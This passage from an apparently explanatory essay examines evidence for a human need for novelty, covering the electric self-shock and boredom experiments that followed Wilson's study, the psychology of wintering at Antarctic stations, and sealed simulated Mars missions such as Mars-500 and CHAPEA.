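In the second experiment, people tried every shock before the waiting period, so fewer should have pressed if the motive was to find out what unfamiliar shocks felt like. The share who pressed fell from 89 to 80 per cent, and the familiar shock now had the highest median, though the differences between buttons were not reliable. Eder and colleagues report the fall as statistically significant (p = 0.026). Their figure matches a test that treats the first experiment's 89 per cent as exact, although it came from only 70 people.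 A standard comparison of the two groups, with the same correction, gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the fall could well be chance.

The median number of shocks also more than doubled, from 10 to 22, and one person pressed the button 605 times. This doesn't fit well with the idea that trying the shocks satisfied people's curiosity. But different people took part in each experiment, and individuals varied so much that the medians are only a rough guide.

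The third experiment replaced the random button with one that did nothing. A person who only wanted a distraction could now press something harmless, but 30 of the 34 participants still took shocks. They pressed the button for the weaker shock most, a median of 13.5 times, compared with 7.5 for the familiar shock, 6.5 for the harmless button and 5.5 for the strong shock. They reliably chose the weaker shock more often than the two more painful ones, but not more often than the harmless button. Most people seem to have wanted to feel something that didn't hurt much.

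In the fourth experiment, Eder's team tried to make thinking easier or more unpleasant. Some participants listed eight pleasant topics beforehand and others eight unpleasant ones, and a new topic from the list appeared on the screen every 45 seconds. A third group answered trivia questions beforehand and got no topics. Mood rose with pleasant topics and fell with unpleasant ones, but people in the three groups were about equally likely to shock themselves. A sample of 91 is too small to rule out a modest difference.

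The sex difference in Wilson's study did not reappear. Across the four experiments, men and women were about equally likely to shock themselves and took a similar number of shocks.

### Curiosity or escape

Three of these results are evidence that escape from thinking was not the main motive. People took strong shocks when weaker ones were available, took shocks when a harmless button was available, and took them despite having pleasant thoughts. In the first three experiments, participants also rated the waiting period as slightly pleasant on average, which is hard to reconcile with a need to escape it.

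The timing of the presses, which Eder's group recorded in its last two experiments, also fits escape poorly. People first pressed after an average of 47 seconds in one experiment and 29 seconds in the other, pressed most in the first few minutes, and then pressed less and less. Boredom with an empty room should build up and increase pressing over time, as it seemed to do in the Yawata and colleagues experiment with mice and air puffs. But curiosity about a button is strongest at the start and fades as the person learns what the button does.

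Berlyne called this pattern specific exploration, the search for a particular missing piece of information. The experimenter gave participants both something to be curious about and a way to find out. Someone in an empty room without a button would have had no reason to wonder about shocks.

Eder and colleagues nevertheless say only that curiosity may have made the shocks attractive. They did not measure curiosity directly, and participants showed no clear preference for the random button. Their evidence was the spread of presses across all the buttons, the drop in presses between the first two experiments, and what people said afterwards. Many said they were curious, for instance about how two shocks would differ, and some had doubted that the buttons did what the experimenters claimed. Others may have been testing how much they could take, which would help explain why a few people pressed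 hundreds of times.

Eder and colleagues also left open the possibility that people shocked themselves to escape their thoughts. People may have chosen a strong shock over a weak one, despite the extra pain, because they expected it to distract them better. The group suggested testing this by offering activities that are equally unpleasant but not equally distracting.

The setting may have raised the numbers as well. The experimenter wired each person to a stimulator, spent some time adjusting it and provided large labelled buttons, which suggested that pressing was expected. In the last two experiments, but not the first two, Eder's group asked participants whether they had understood that pressing was optional, and removed five who had not. With a single button, 45 per cent of Wilson's students shocked themselves, as did 59 per cent of participants in Eder's only single-button experiment,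 compared with 80 per cent or more of those given a row of four buttons.

Eder's work is the closest thing to a replication. Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of Study 10 by late 2026.

### Dull films

In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom* (2015), Havermans and colleagues at Maastricht University asked whether bored people want something pleasant or will take anything that breaks the boredom. For an hour, participants watched either a documentary or a short clip that kept repeating. In one experiment they could eat chocolate, and in a parallel one they could give themselves shocks. Those who watched the repeating clip ate more chocolate and shocked themselves more. The shock experiment provided the comparison missing from Study 10, because everyone could shock themselves but only some people had something dull to watch.

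In 2016 Chantal Nederkoorn and her colleagues tested whether any bad mood would have the same effect. The 69 participants watched a dull, sad or neutral film. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the dull film was an 83-second clip of table tennis, repeated for an hour. The bored group gave themselves more and stronger shocks than the other two groups. The sad group took no more shocks than the neutral group, although their mood was as bad as the bored group's. Participants who had ever hurt themselves on purpose took more shocks than others during the first 15 minutes, but not over the whole hour.

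According to a British Psychological Society digest, Nederkoorn's team acknowledged that their sample was small and included no patients. But they found it worrying that an hour of monotony could lead healthy students to shock themselves, and compared this to self-harm in solitary confinement.

The Maastricht laboratory's later work supports the effect but makes it look less robust. In 2022 it tested 146 people with a 42-minute film and added a film meant to provoke anger. Boredom increased the number of shocks only among people who had hurt themselves before, and by chance the boredom group had more of these people. Even this result was reliable only after the researchers replaced three participants' extremely high counts with less extreme ones. Among people who took any shocks, the bored ones chose a higher intensity, relative to their own pain threshold, than those who saw the neutral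 film.

People in real life can usually choose something better than a shock, so the researchers then replaced the shocks with two four-second sounds, a screaming pig and birdsong. The 129 participants each spent 15 minutes typing one word over and over, describing their journey to university, or writing about something that had made them angry. They could play either sound whenever they liked, and all three groups preferred the birdsong. On average, the people typing one word played the scream about five more times than those describing their journey, and the birdsong about 13 more times.

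Boredom led people to take more of whatever was available, even something they disliked when they could get something pleasant by pressing a different key. Typing a single word also leaves more attention free than writing a story does, which could account for part of the difference. Still, because of its comparison groups, this experiment is better evidence than Study 10 that monotony itself makes people more willing to accept unpleasant input.

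Participants had heard both sounds before they started, and neither sound ever changed, so the result is not evidence of a wish for novelty in the strict sense. They may have used the pig sound simply as an interruption, or alternated between the two sounds for variety.

### Whether a quarter of an hour can show a drive

The review *Boredom and curiosity* describes boredom as a hunger for information and curiosity as the appetite for it. In this account, boredom drives people to leave surroundings that offer nothing new, while curiosity draws them towards something in particular. The Maastricht experiments varied how dull the surroundings were, so they mostly measured the effect of boredom. Eder's experiments kept the surroundings equally bare for everyone and varied the buttons, so they mostly measured the effect of curiosity. Study 10 varied neither the surroundings nor the buttons, so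 it cannot separate the two effects.

A novelty drive would have to grow stronger the longer it went unmet, and 15 minutes is a short time for that. The McGill students took some hours to grow restless, and Jones's volunteers pressed more as the days passed. Wilson's and Eder's participants had come in from an ordinary day, and an experimenter had just attached electrodes to them and given them shocks. Looking for a novelty drive in them is like looking for hunger 15 minutes after lunch, so those who pressed the button were probably not doing so because of an unmet need for novelty.

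Researchers could still learn from the time course by varying the wait. They could let everyone feel the shock several times, then leave different groups in the bare room for zero, one or four hours before switching on the button. Curiosity about the shock should be about the same in each group, so if people pressed more after longer waits, that would be evidence of a growing need. None of the shock experiments did this. Nederkoorn's film lasted an hour, but her participants could shock themselves throughout.

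Krpan compared a short wait with a long one differently, by asking which needs predicted how badly people coped. In the short version, 519 American adults spent 12 minutes at home trying to entertain themselves with their thoughts. Afterwards they rated the experience, filled in the questionnaire on their needs for people, material things and new sensations, and reported how long they had spent doing something else, which averaged two and a half minutes.

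People who scored higher on the need for material things were more bored, had more unwanted thoughts, found it harder to concentrate and felt a stronger urge to check their phones. They also cheated for about 28 seconds longer for each extra point on the seven-point scale. The need for new sensations predicted almost nothing except difficulty finding things to think about. People with a greater need for company found the 12 minutes more pleasant.

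The long version covered 10 days of COVID-19 restrictions and included 1,992 people in dozens of countries. Here the need for material things did not predict how people felt, but the other two needs did. People with a stronger need for new sensations found the period less meaningful, had more negative emotions and were more depressed. They also left the house more often, although many of those trips may have been legal.

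Krpan suggested that people who need company or novelty can go without it for a while, whereas the wish to pick up a phone is momentary. If so, a fifteen-minute test mostly measures the wrong need. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups were different people, and those under restrictions still had their possessions and could order more, so there was little reason to expect a need for material things to show up. The links with the need for new sensations were also small, and a questionnaire cannot establish that going without novelty caused the low mood.

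## Wintering in Antarctica

A need that grows slowly has far more time to produce effects during an Antarctic winter than during an afternoon in a laboratory. For six to nine months, almost nobody can leave a station and almost nothing new arrives. Winter staff have work, company and warm rooms, so they are closer than volunteers in laboratory cubicles to the ideal test subject, who would lack little except novelty.

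### What winter takes away

In *On the Ice*, Palinkas, a polar crew researcher at the University of California, San Diego, summarised data on more than 1,100 Americans who had wintered in Antarctica since 1963. Around 2000, when he was writing, McMurdo, the main US station, held up to 1,100 people in summer and about 200 in winter, while the South Pole station went from 200 to 50. Darkness and weather stopped travel from February until August at McMurdo and until October at the Pole.

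People who winter in Antarctica lose daylight, new faces, travel and most changes of scene. Cold, darkness and safety rules keep them from spending much time outdoors. Concordia, a French-Italian station 1,000 kilometres inland, is the clearest example of what they keep. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van deVijver and Smith, 2018) reports on two crews there. A winter crew of 15 or 16 has a cook, a doctor, a gym, private sleeping quarters and rooms for films and music. During the study, crews also had a satellite telephone and limited email, but no internet.

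Winter therefore brings monotony, confinement and a kind of social isolation in which people miss their families but see too much of one another. Winterers at McMurdo and the Pole complained of gossip and a lack of privacy, and spent up to 60 per cent of their free time alone in their rooms. They found isolation and confinement harder to live with than the physical conditions.

### Low mood and poor sleep

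In 1898–99, the crew of the *Belgica* became the first group known to winter inside the Antarctic Circle. The ship's physician, Frederick Cook, wrote of the cold's "soul-depressing effects", according to ExplorersWeb's *Stir-Crazy in Antarctica*. Researchers now use the term "winter-over syndrome" for a mixture of low mood, irritability, poor sleep and trouble concentrating.

The syndrome is common and usually mild. Of the people Palinkas interviewed about the 1989 winter at McMurdo, 64 per cent reported trouble sleeping, 62 per cent had felt depressed, 52 per cent had trouble with concentration or memory, and 48 per cent had been more irritable than usual. These figures include anyone who had the problem at any point in the winter. Nobody asked a similar group at home the same questions, so the figures do not show how much of the trouble Antarctica caused.

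About 5 per cent of winterers had symptoms that met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. That is no higher than the rate among Americans in general, but the winterers had all passed a psychiatric screening.

Among 657 men who wintered at eight stations between 1963 and 1974, symptoms increased from early to late winter in 63 per cent, fell in 28 per cent and stayed the same in the rest. The men who improved had less need for company and affection than those who got worse.

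Men who had reported a lot of boredom at screening later got lower ratings from colleagues and supervisors for their work, emotional stability and ability to get along with others. This fits the idea that some people have a stronger novelty drive than others and suffer more when it goes unmet. But people who are often bored at home might do worse in any job.

The harsher a station's surroundings, the less its men complained of feeling blue, lonely, irritated or tense. This does not fit well with the idea that a bleak environment lowers mood by depriving people of stimulation. In 1991, people at McMurdo also scored higher for depression than people at the Pole, where the station was smaller and the isolation longer. Palinkas thought that some people benefit from meeting a severe challenge. Tougher people may also have volunteered for the harsher stations.

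The other people at a station may matter more than the landscape. Palinkas compared three South Pole crews from the early 1990s. One had split into cliques that spent their free time in the biomedical area, the library or the bar, and its members were more tense, depressed and angry all winter than those of a crew with one large central group. All three crews lived in the same landscape, but with only one crew of each kind, the difference could have had causes other than the cliques.

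### The Antarctic stare

Some winterers drift into a vacant state they call "long-eye" or the "Antarctic stare". The British Psychological Society describes it as a 20-foot stare in a 10-foot room. People in this state lose track of what is happening around them. One winterer suggested to Palinkas that it might be a defence for people who were unhappy or not getting along with the others.

Researchers have linked the stare to hypnosis. In the early 1980s the psychologist Arreed Barabasz and his colleagues reported that people became easier to hypnotise after a stay in Antarctica. But they described the isolation as brief and the results as preliminary in the title of a 1983 paper, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a whole winter. The finding also differs from the McGill claim about propaganda, since people who are easier to hypnotise are not necessarily more likely to believe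 in ghosts.

Sandal and colleagues found a milder version of the same withdrawal at Concordia, where 27 people filled in monthly questionnaires about their mood and how they coped with problems. Positive feelings, such as interest, enthusiasm and excitement, were lowest around midwinter, as was the use of every coping strategy on the questionnaire, including avoidance. The researchers had expected avoidance and negative feelings to increase at midwinter, but negative feelings stayed low throughout.

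The researchers called this "psychological hibernation" and suggested that it might be a healthy way to get through the worst months, but acknowledged that people may have been reluctant to admit distress. The crew may also have used fewer coping strategies because they had fewer problems while the station was quiet.

If hibernation is real, it counts against a simple comparison between novelty and food, because these crews became less interested in things generally as midwinter approached. A volunteer crew on a simulated flight to Mars also reported needing less stimulation late in its confinement, and the soldiers at Monterey who withdrew from others and resented a tune reacted similarly. But Sandal's team asked about mood and coping and did not offer anyone something new to see or hear, so lethargic people might still have been eager to watch a new film.

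### Is the third quarter the worst?

In 1991 Robert Bechtel and Amy Berning proposed that morale in isolated groups is lowest in the third quarter of a stay, however long the stay is. The usual explanation is that people pass the halfway point and realise they still have half the stay left. This "third-quarter phenomenon" became well known among space mission planners, but the Antarctic data support it only weakly.

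| Group | How mood changed |
|---|---|
| 657 men at eight stations, 1963–1974 | Symptoms increased from early to late winter in most men |
| South Pole crews, 1991–1994 | Worse in the second half of winter than in the first |
| 22 people in a study of thyroid function | Worst in July and November, best in March |
| 27 people at Concordia | Positive mood lowest around midwinter, negative mood low throughout |

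Palinkas took the South Pole result as a sign of the third-quarter phenomenon, but mood there stayed poor in the fourth quarter too. Elsewhere in the same paper he describes a nearly opposite pattern, in which symptoms peak at midwinter, ease in the third quarter and return at the end.

Sandal and colleagues also placed their midwinter low in the third quarter, but the crews stayed from early February to November, so midwinter in June fell near the halfway point. Positive mood tended to improve from June onwards. According to *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, several other studies have also failed to confirm the third-quarter effect, and its existence remains controversial.

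Midwinter complicates all of these studies, because a crew that arrives in summer reaches the middle of its stay at about the darkest time of year. Hormones may also contribute to the changes in mood. In the thyroid study, the rise and fall of mood closely matched the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, which changes during long exposure to cold.

Even a solid third-quarter effect would be weak evidence for a novelty drive. An unmet drive should make the end of the stay the worst part, because by then the crew has gone longest without new things. If people feel better as the end approaches, their mood depends on what they expect as well as on what they have missed.

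### Brain scans at Neumayer

In 2019 Alexander Stahn, a physiologist then at the Charité hospital in Berlin, and his colleagues published the best-known evidence that a polar winter changes the brain. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain* (2019), five men and four women spent 14 months at the German station Neumayer III, including nine months cut off from the outside world. They took computer tests of memory, attention and spatial thinking before, during and after the stay, and gave regular blood samples. The researchers also scanned their brains before and after the stay, and gave the same tests to nine people who stayed at home.

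The researchers focused on the hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation. The medical news site the limbic reports that one part of it, the dentate gyrus, shrank by about 7.2 per cent relative to the controls in the eight crew members who had scans. Three regions of the cortex also lost grey matter. Blood levels of BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells grow, had fallen after about three months and were still low six weeks after the crew came home. People usually improve when they repeat a test, but crew members whose dentate gyrus had shrunk more improved less.

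Stahn suspected that monotony contributed to the brain shrinkage. In *Scientists' brains shrank a bit after an extended stay in Antarctica*, he told Science News that the white desert looks exciting at first, "but then it's always the same." He noted that rats learn better in cages with companions or things to explore than alone in bare ones. He expected the changes in people to reverse, because the hippocampus responds strongly to stimulation as well as to stress.

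A larger study at Concordia tested this. Its plan, *Neurostructural, Cognitive, and Physiologic Changes During a 1-Year Antarctic Winter-Over Mission*, called for scanning 25 crew members from the 2015 and 2016 winters before they left, just after they returned and six months later. Roalf and colleagues published the results in 2025 and described the loss of grey matter as transient. Marazziti and colleagues write that the crew's brains had partly recovered after five months. The loss was smaller in people who slept better and exercised steadily, according to the scoping review *Exercise and physiological monitoring in isolated, confined and extreme environments*.

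These findings do not isolate the effect of monotony, because the crew and the people at home also differed in light, cold, company, exercise, sleep and freedom to leave. Stahn's team acknowledged that it was hard to say which parts of the expedition amounted to social or environmental deprivation.

Thin air cannot explain the Neumayer result, because Neumayer is near sea level, whereas Concordia stands at 3,232 metres. Darkness does not fully explain it either, because BDNF had already dropped after three months, before the darkest part of the winter. The link with sleep and exercise suggests a cause other than a lack of novelty, though boredom may itself make people sleep badly and exercise less.

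Cognitive test results are no clearer. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* (Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues, 2016) found no decline in a Concordia crew's performance over six rounds of attention tests. The study had no control group and did not test the crew before the stay, so it could have missed an early drop.

A better test would vary the supply of novelty while keeping other conditions, such as darkness, cold and colleagues, the same. A station could give half its crew new films, music and books every week and give the other half the same amount all at once at the start. If the first group slept better, stayed more interested in things and lost less brain volume, novelty would be the most likely reason.

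### Rule-breaking, violence and legend

Unauthorised walks are the behaviour at Antarctic stations that looks most like a hunger for change. Palinkas writes that some people ignored or dodged the rule to file a plan before leaving the station because they wanted to escape the community and enjoy the wilderness for a few hours. Several members of McMurdo's search-and-rescue team once left for a weekend on the slopes of Mount Erebus without telling anyone. Bad weather delayed their return, and the rest of the station shunned them for putting themselves and potential rescuers at risk.

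These acts were drastic because people accepted danger and lost standing for a change of scene. They had light, warmth and plenty to do indoors, so they were not seeking just any stimulation. It is harder to tell whether they wanted to see something new or to get away from their colleagues, and Palinkas's description mentions both.

Violent incidents get more attention but fit the theory less well. In February 2025, a member of the nine-person team at South Africa's SANAE IV base allegedly assaulted a colleague. The team had left Cape Town on 1 February, and the government heard of the assault on 27 February, according to Macao News. ABC News reported in *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* that a team member had written to the authorities saying the man had attacked the base leader and made threats.

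Officials said the dispute was over a change of schedule, according to Al Jazeera's *South Africa's Antarctica base hit by assault claims*. SAnews's *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base* (2025) reports that the man apologised in writing and agreed to a psychological evaluation, while the department arranged almost daily mediation and began disciplinary proceedings. In late March officials were still investigating the assault and a separate allegation of sexual harassment, according to Modise's *SA-Antarctica saga* (2025). Whatever the full cause, months of monotony cannot explain the assault, because the team had been away for less than four weeks and winter had not begun.

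In April 1984 the doctor at Argentina's Almirante Brown station burned it down. By the usual account, he had learned that he would have to stay for the winter. If so, he took an extreme step to get out, but he did it because he dreaded the coming winter, before he had been through it.

In October 2018, at the end of a winter at Russia's Bellingshausen station, an engineer stabbed a welder, who survived. Newspapers around the world, citing unnamed sources, reported that the welder kept giving away the endings of books the engineer was reading, which would make the stabbing a response to lost novelty. Other reports said that the welder had taunted the engineer by offering him money to dance on a table. A court in St Petersburg closed the case in 2019 after the two men made peace, so no trial established the motive.

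In an older story that is close to pure legend, a scientist at the Soviet station Vostok attacked a colleague with an ice axe in 1959 after losing a game of chess. Versions differ on whether the victim died, and none cites an official record.

### People who adapt, and people who go back

Far more often, winterers adapt by rearranging their lives. One of the most successful at McMurdo was a 29-year-old man whom Palinkas calls Chris. He worked nights, ate and slept at his workplace, and avoided the rest of the station so completely that a colleague proposed selling T-shirts that read "I saw Chris". The few people who worked with him found him pleasant, funny and almost free of winter-over symptoms. He had further reduced his already limited social contact and activity, and he seemed better for it.

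Some winter crews invent their own events. At the South Pole, people join the Three Hundred Club by sitting in a sauna at 200°F (93°C) and then running outside into −100°F (−73°C) wearing only boots. Palinkas describes this as an initiation that sets the crew apart from people back home. The sensation is also intense and new, though painful, so the run could be a sign of stimulus hunger. But students hold initiations in places with plenty of new things to do, so a lack of novelty may not be needed to explain the club.

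Some people seem to benefit from the winter. Palinkas compared 328 US Navy men who had wintered at small stations with 2,396 who had volunteered and passed the same screening but served elsewhere. Over an average of about five years, the winterers had 20 per cent fewer first admissions to hospital. They also had 73 per cent fewer first admissions for tumours. A year in Antarctica is unlikely to have prevented tumours, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Even so, these results make lasting harm from an ordinary winter seem unlikely.

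Nine of the 27 people in Sandal and colleagues' study had wintered in Antarctica before. Pay, scientific work and love of the place could all have drawn them back, but they returned knowing how little changes there between February and November.

Winterers disagree about whether they want the change that spring brings. In *Winter Brain* (2026), a blog post from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, someone near the end of a winter looks forward to the sun, fresh food, new people and home. Palinkas, however, found that winterers almost universally resented the replacements who arrived at the end and disrupted or criticised their routines. But newcomers also bring noise and the loss of a hard-won place in a small community, so people may dislike the visitors and still be glad of their news.

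## Simulated missions to Mars

Antarctic crews can go outside and see the light and weather change. Space agencies have removed even that variety by sealing volunteers into mock spacecraft. The longest of these simulations, Mars-500, kept six men inside for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011, while researchers recorded their movements minute by minute.

### Seventeen months in a sealed chamber

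The Institute for Biomedical Problems in Moscow ran Mars-500 in a 550-cubic-metre chamber of linked modules. The six crewmen, three Russian, two European and one Chinese, had trained together. They worked five days a week on maintenance, exercise and scientific experiments. Belavy, Gast and colleagues (2013) note in *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* that all the food and other supplies went in before the hatch closed. The men communicated with the outside only by email and video message, with delays of up to 20 minutes, so almost nothing new could reach them except words and pictures.

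In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tested the men's alertness every week and gave them questionnaires on mood, depression, stress and conflict. None of the questionnaires measured boredom. The evidence on boredom comes mainly from interviews after the mission and from a log kept by Wang, a crew member who wrote *During the Long Way to Mars* (2014) with Jing and colleagues.

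### A crew that slowed down

Between the first and last quarters of the mission, the time each man spent awake and active fell by 7 per cent, or about 1.1 hours a day, according to wrist-monitor data in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*, by Basner, Dinges and colleagues. The men spent roughly half of those 1.1 hours sleeping instead and the other half resting.

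Activity fell fastest in the first three months, which the crew remembered as their most enthusiastic, so monotony is a poor explanation for the early drop. The men also rated their workload highest in the first quarter and slept least in the first 40 days, so they may have been settling in. Activity then fell slowly for about 13 months, on days off as well as working days, even though the men's workload ratings had stopped falling. Monotony is a more plausible explanation for this slower decline.

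In the last 20 days, the men suddenly moved more and slept less. Their workload had not increased, and mission managers attributed the change to anticipation of the end. The prospect of getting out seems to have energised the men even though their surroundings had not changed.

Despite their inactivity, the crew felt less physically exhausted in the last quarter of the mission than in the first, and about as vigorous. They also reacted faster in the second half, probably because they were sleeping more. At Monterey, by contrast, the soldiers who stayed grew more restless each day. The difference may be because people become restless at first and inactive later, or because the soldiers had nothing to do while the Mars-500 crew had a full working week.

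### Six men in the same rooms

Basner and colleagues identified the men only by letters.

| Man | Activity and sleep | Mood and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| a | Took daytime naps, which lengthened later in the mission | Reported no symptoms of depression |
| b | Drifted onto a day of about 25 hours | Reported no symptoms of depression |
| c | Kept normal hours | Reported no symptoms of depression, but felt tired |
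| d | Nearly twice as active while awake as the others | Almost no distress |
| e | Kept normal hours | Symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of weeks; reported half of all conflicts |
| f | Developed insomnia and slept 6.5 hours a night | High stress; reported a third of all conflicts |

The crew's average depression score was 2.2 out of 100, but almost all of it came from one man, e. He may have been more honest than the others rather than more depressed. Before the mission, he scored 25 out of 100 on a test of how much people present themselves in a flattering way, while the others scored between 56 and 81.

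Basner and colleagues concluded that two men, c and d, had no disturbed behaviour or psychological distress. This is generous to c, who rated himself almost as tired as f, the man with insomnia.

More than half of the variation in the men's ratings came from stable differences between them, many of which appeared early. Some ratings did change over time. Feelings of confusion, for example, rose from 4.6 to 7.7 out of 100 between the first and last quarters. But if a need had grown for 17 months, each man's ratings should have changed more.

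### New tasks, then closed doors

Halfway through the mission, the simulated spacecraft reached Mars, and three of the men went to the "surface". The landing period brought new work, such as moving supplies, walking in spacesuits and driving a robot. According to Wang and colleagues, the crew had enjoyed the first two or three months and then become low, sluggish and bored. Their spirits improved as the landing approached, and the new tasks increased their enthusiasm and energy.

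After the landing, the old routine returned. Most of the men lost interest in talking and shut themselves in their private cabins. Even new mail hardly excited them. This lasted four or five months, until they realised that only two or three months remained. Then they talked more and spent more time together on entertainment, but they became impatient with requests from outside.

The simulated landing is the best evidence from Mars-500 that new things can relieve monotony, but it was also the purpose of the whole simulation, marked the halfway point and attracted public attention. Comparing the three men who walked on the simulated Martian surface with the three who did not could have separated some of these causes. Basner's team did not publish this comparison because it withheld the men's roles to protect their privacy.

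The crew's recollections also don't always match the measurements. Wang and colleagues write that the men slept badly after the landing, but the wrist monitors recorded more sleep then than before. The paper also describes more conflict with outside staff towards the end, but the weekly questionnaires recorded 23 conflicts with mission control before the landing period and 12 after it. The men may have remembered one bad period as a trend.

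Withdrawing to a cabin doesn't necessarily mean losing interest in new things either, since cameras covered the common areas and the men could escape them only in the sleeping quarters and washrooms. The crew's lukewarm response to mail is stronger evidence of lost interest, because a letter offers news and contact for almost no effort. Their response was a milder version of the reaction of the soldiers at Monterey who resented hearing a tune.

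### Old pictures and new ones

Wang's team also tested the crew's response to novelty directly, though for another purpose. In eight sessions during the mission, each man rated how pleasant and how exciting he found 50 photographs of things like babies, household objects and snakes. Fifteen photographs appeared in every session, and the other 35 were new each time.

The men's ratings of excitement did not change significantly for either set of pictures, whereas a growing hunger for novelty should have made the new pictures more and more exciting. This is weak evidence against a growing hunger, because the men could not refuse or prolong the scheduled viewing, and six men are too few to reveal a modest change.

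The one apparent change came around days 366 and 421, when the men's ratings of the new unpleasant pictures moved closer to their ratings of the pleasant ones. Their ratings of the repeated pictures did not shift in this way. People short of stimulation might well become more tolerant of an ugly picture as long as it is new, just as the mink in bare cages were more tolerant of unpleasant objects.

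Wang and colleagues proposed instead that the men were protecting themselves from upsetting material. A simpler possibility is that low mood dulled their reactions. When a man's mood was worse, he tended to rate unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant and pleasant pictures as less pleasant. A hunger for novelty would have raised both ratings. But these correlations pool repeated ratings by the same six men, so they are less certain than they look.

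### What it means that nobody left

All six men finished the Mars-500 mission, although they could have left at any time. About half the sailors in the Navy's dark rooms asked to leave within a week. This difference cannot show that the Mars-500 crew had no desire for novelty, because they had far more to lose by leaving. They had trained for the mission, three space agencies had chosen them, and the world's press was watching. They were also paid around $100,000 each, according to press reports. Their persistence shows only that whatever they missed mattered less to them than these reasons to stay.

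Early departures from other simulations also provide little evidence about novelty. In an earlier 240-day simulation in Moscow, with overlapping crews that had not trained together, one man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. In 2018 a crew in Hawaii ended its mission after a few days, when one member received an electric shock and another withdrew over safety. Neither the conflict nor the safety problems had any obvious connection to monotony.

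Crew members who stay in a simulated mission can still be physically affected. In a 105-day trial run for Mars-500, the crew's stress hormones did not rise, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. Cortisol did rise over the 520-day mission, and Marazziti and colleagues add that exercise may have compensated for some of the strain. The comparison suggests that some effect accumulates between three and 17 months, but it can't be identified from cortisol levels.

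### Hawaii, Moscow and Houston

Later simulations varied what crews could see and do. In HI-SEAS, which the University of Hawaii ran with NASA funding, six people at a time lived in a dome on the slopes of the volcano Mauna Loa for up to a year. They could explore lava fields in mock spacesuits, so their surroundings were much more varied than those of the Mars-500 crew. The Moscow institute later hosted SIRIUS, a series of simulated trips to the Moon that lengthened from 17 days in 2017 to a year in 2023–24.

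NASA's own simulation, CHAPEA, is closer to Mars-500 in monotony. Four people live for 378 days in a 1,700-square-foot 3D-printed habitat inside a hangar in Houston, and they take simulated Mars walks in an enclosure of red sand. The first crew came out in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its medical officer said the time "went by quickly", while *One year on 'Mars'* (Aubourg, 2024) reported that the commander had occasionally struggled with boredom. Both were looking back on something they had just completed and were proud of, and neither remark describes how the crew felt at a particular point in the mission, such as month eight.

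The second crew entered on 19 October 2025 and left on 31 October 2026. Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, notes that they had no windows, outside sounds or real-time calls. NASA also planned equipment failures and shortages to see how they would cope. The message delay was inconvenient, and the commander told Kluger (2026), in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*, that sending a thumbs-up would add four minutes.

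All four crew members finished the yearlong mission. They remotely piloted a drone and a rover, grew crops and went through a simulated two-week loss of contact with Earth, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026). The flight engineer compared the year to life on a submarine, with the crew keeping track of supplies down to the dish soap. Two weeks of tests and debriefings followed, but NASA has not said when it will publish the results.

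If White was right that people need to have an effect on their surroundings, constant upkeep such as washing dishes could protect a crew even though it is never new. CHAPEA cannot test this, because every crew has had both chores and new tasks.

### Supplying novelty on purpose

Food is the easiest thing to vary. Astronauts often eat too little on long flights, partly because they tire of the menu. The first HI-SEAS crew spent four months in 2013 comparing ready-made meals with meals they cooked themselves from shelf-stable ingredients. Cooking adds variety, but it also gives people something to do and a reason to eat together, so a preference for cooked meals would not by itself show a need for novelty. CHAPEA's first crew had a food system more restricted than the space station's, according to Universe Today's *Volunteers Complete a Simulated Year on Mars*.

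Virtual scenes could provide variety while taking up little space. In 2017 Allison Anderson and her colleagues at Dartmouth College gave 18 people a stressful task and then showed them scenes through a headset. The participants relaxed more with natural landscapes than with an indoor scene. But they had not been living in isolation, and the experiment measured recovery from stress. It did not test whether a headset still helps someone who has been confined for a year and has already seen all the scenes.

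Real space crews have better sources of variety than simulated ones. From the late 1970s, Soviet controllers packed letters and surprise gifts into cargo ships bound for their space stations, and visiting crews provided new company. No controlled study established how much either helped, and a gift from home conveys affection as well as novelty.

Astronauts also find novelty by photographing the Earth. Julie Robinson of NASA and her colleagues examined more than 144,000 photographs taken from the International Space Station between 2001 and 2005, and found that crews had taken more than four in five on their own initiative. The view keeps changing because the station circles the planet every hour and a half. But astronauts also look for their home towns, and a picture of a familiar coastline may ease homesickness more than it satisfies curiosity. If a novelty drive motivates the photography,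 astronauts should take more pictures per free hour as a flight goes on, and should prefer places they have not yet photographed.

A crew on the way to Mars would lose this pastime, because the Earth would shrink to a point of light, but it could still be given new tasks. Wang and colleagues recommended scheduling such tasks on long flights, based on the Mars-500 landing. Giving crews several smaller surprises during the uneventful months, at different times for different crews, would show whether the novelty itself helped.

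### Seeking harder or turning passive

The Mars-500 men became less active, and for some months even news that was easy to get hardly excited them. They responded well to new work, though, and nobody measured how much effort they would have made to get it. Their inactivity alone does not show whether they wanted novelty, since bored people are often sluggish.

Crews already have limited data, which could be used to measure their demand for novelty. Each person could receive a weekly allowance and choose how much to use for unfamiliar films, familiar favourites or messages from family. If the share used for unfamiliar material rose over the months, the crew would be seeking novelty harder despite moving less. If people increasingly left the allowance unused, they would be becoming passive.

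Selection would still limit what such a test could show. Agencies choose people who cope well with confinement, which makes a strong reaction less likely. In Texas Standard's *Back on 'Earth'*, Suzanne Bell of NASA described CHAPEA's first crew as "astronaut-like" and able to remain intact for the whole mission. Selection may also favour people who are good at hiding discomfort, and most of the Mars-500 crew scored high on presenting themselves well.

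Pay can hide a growing need for novelty. If volunteers lose their money by leaving early, they have more to lose and less time left to endure the longer they stay. They could therefore stay even as they become more bored.

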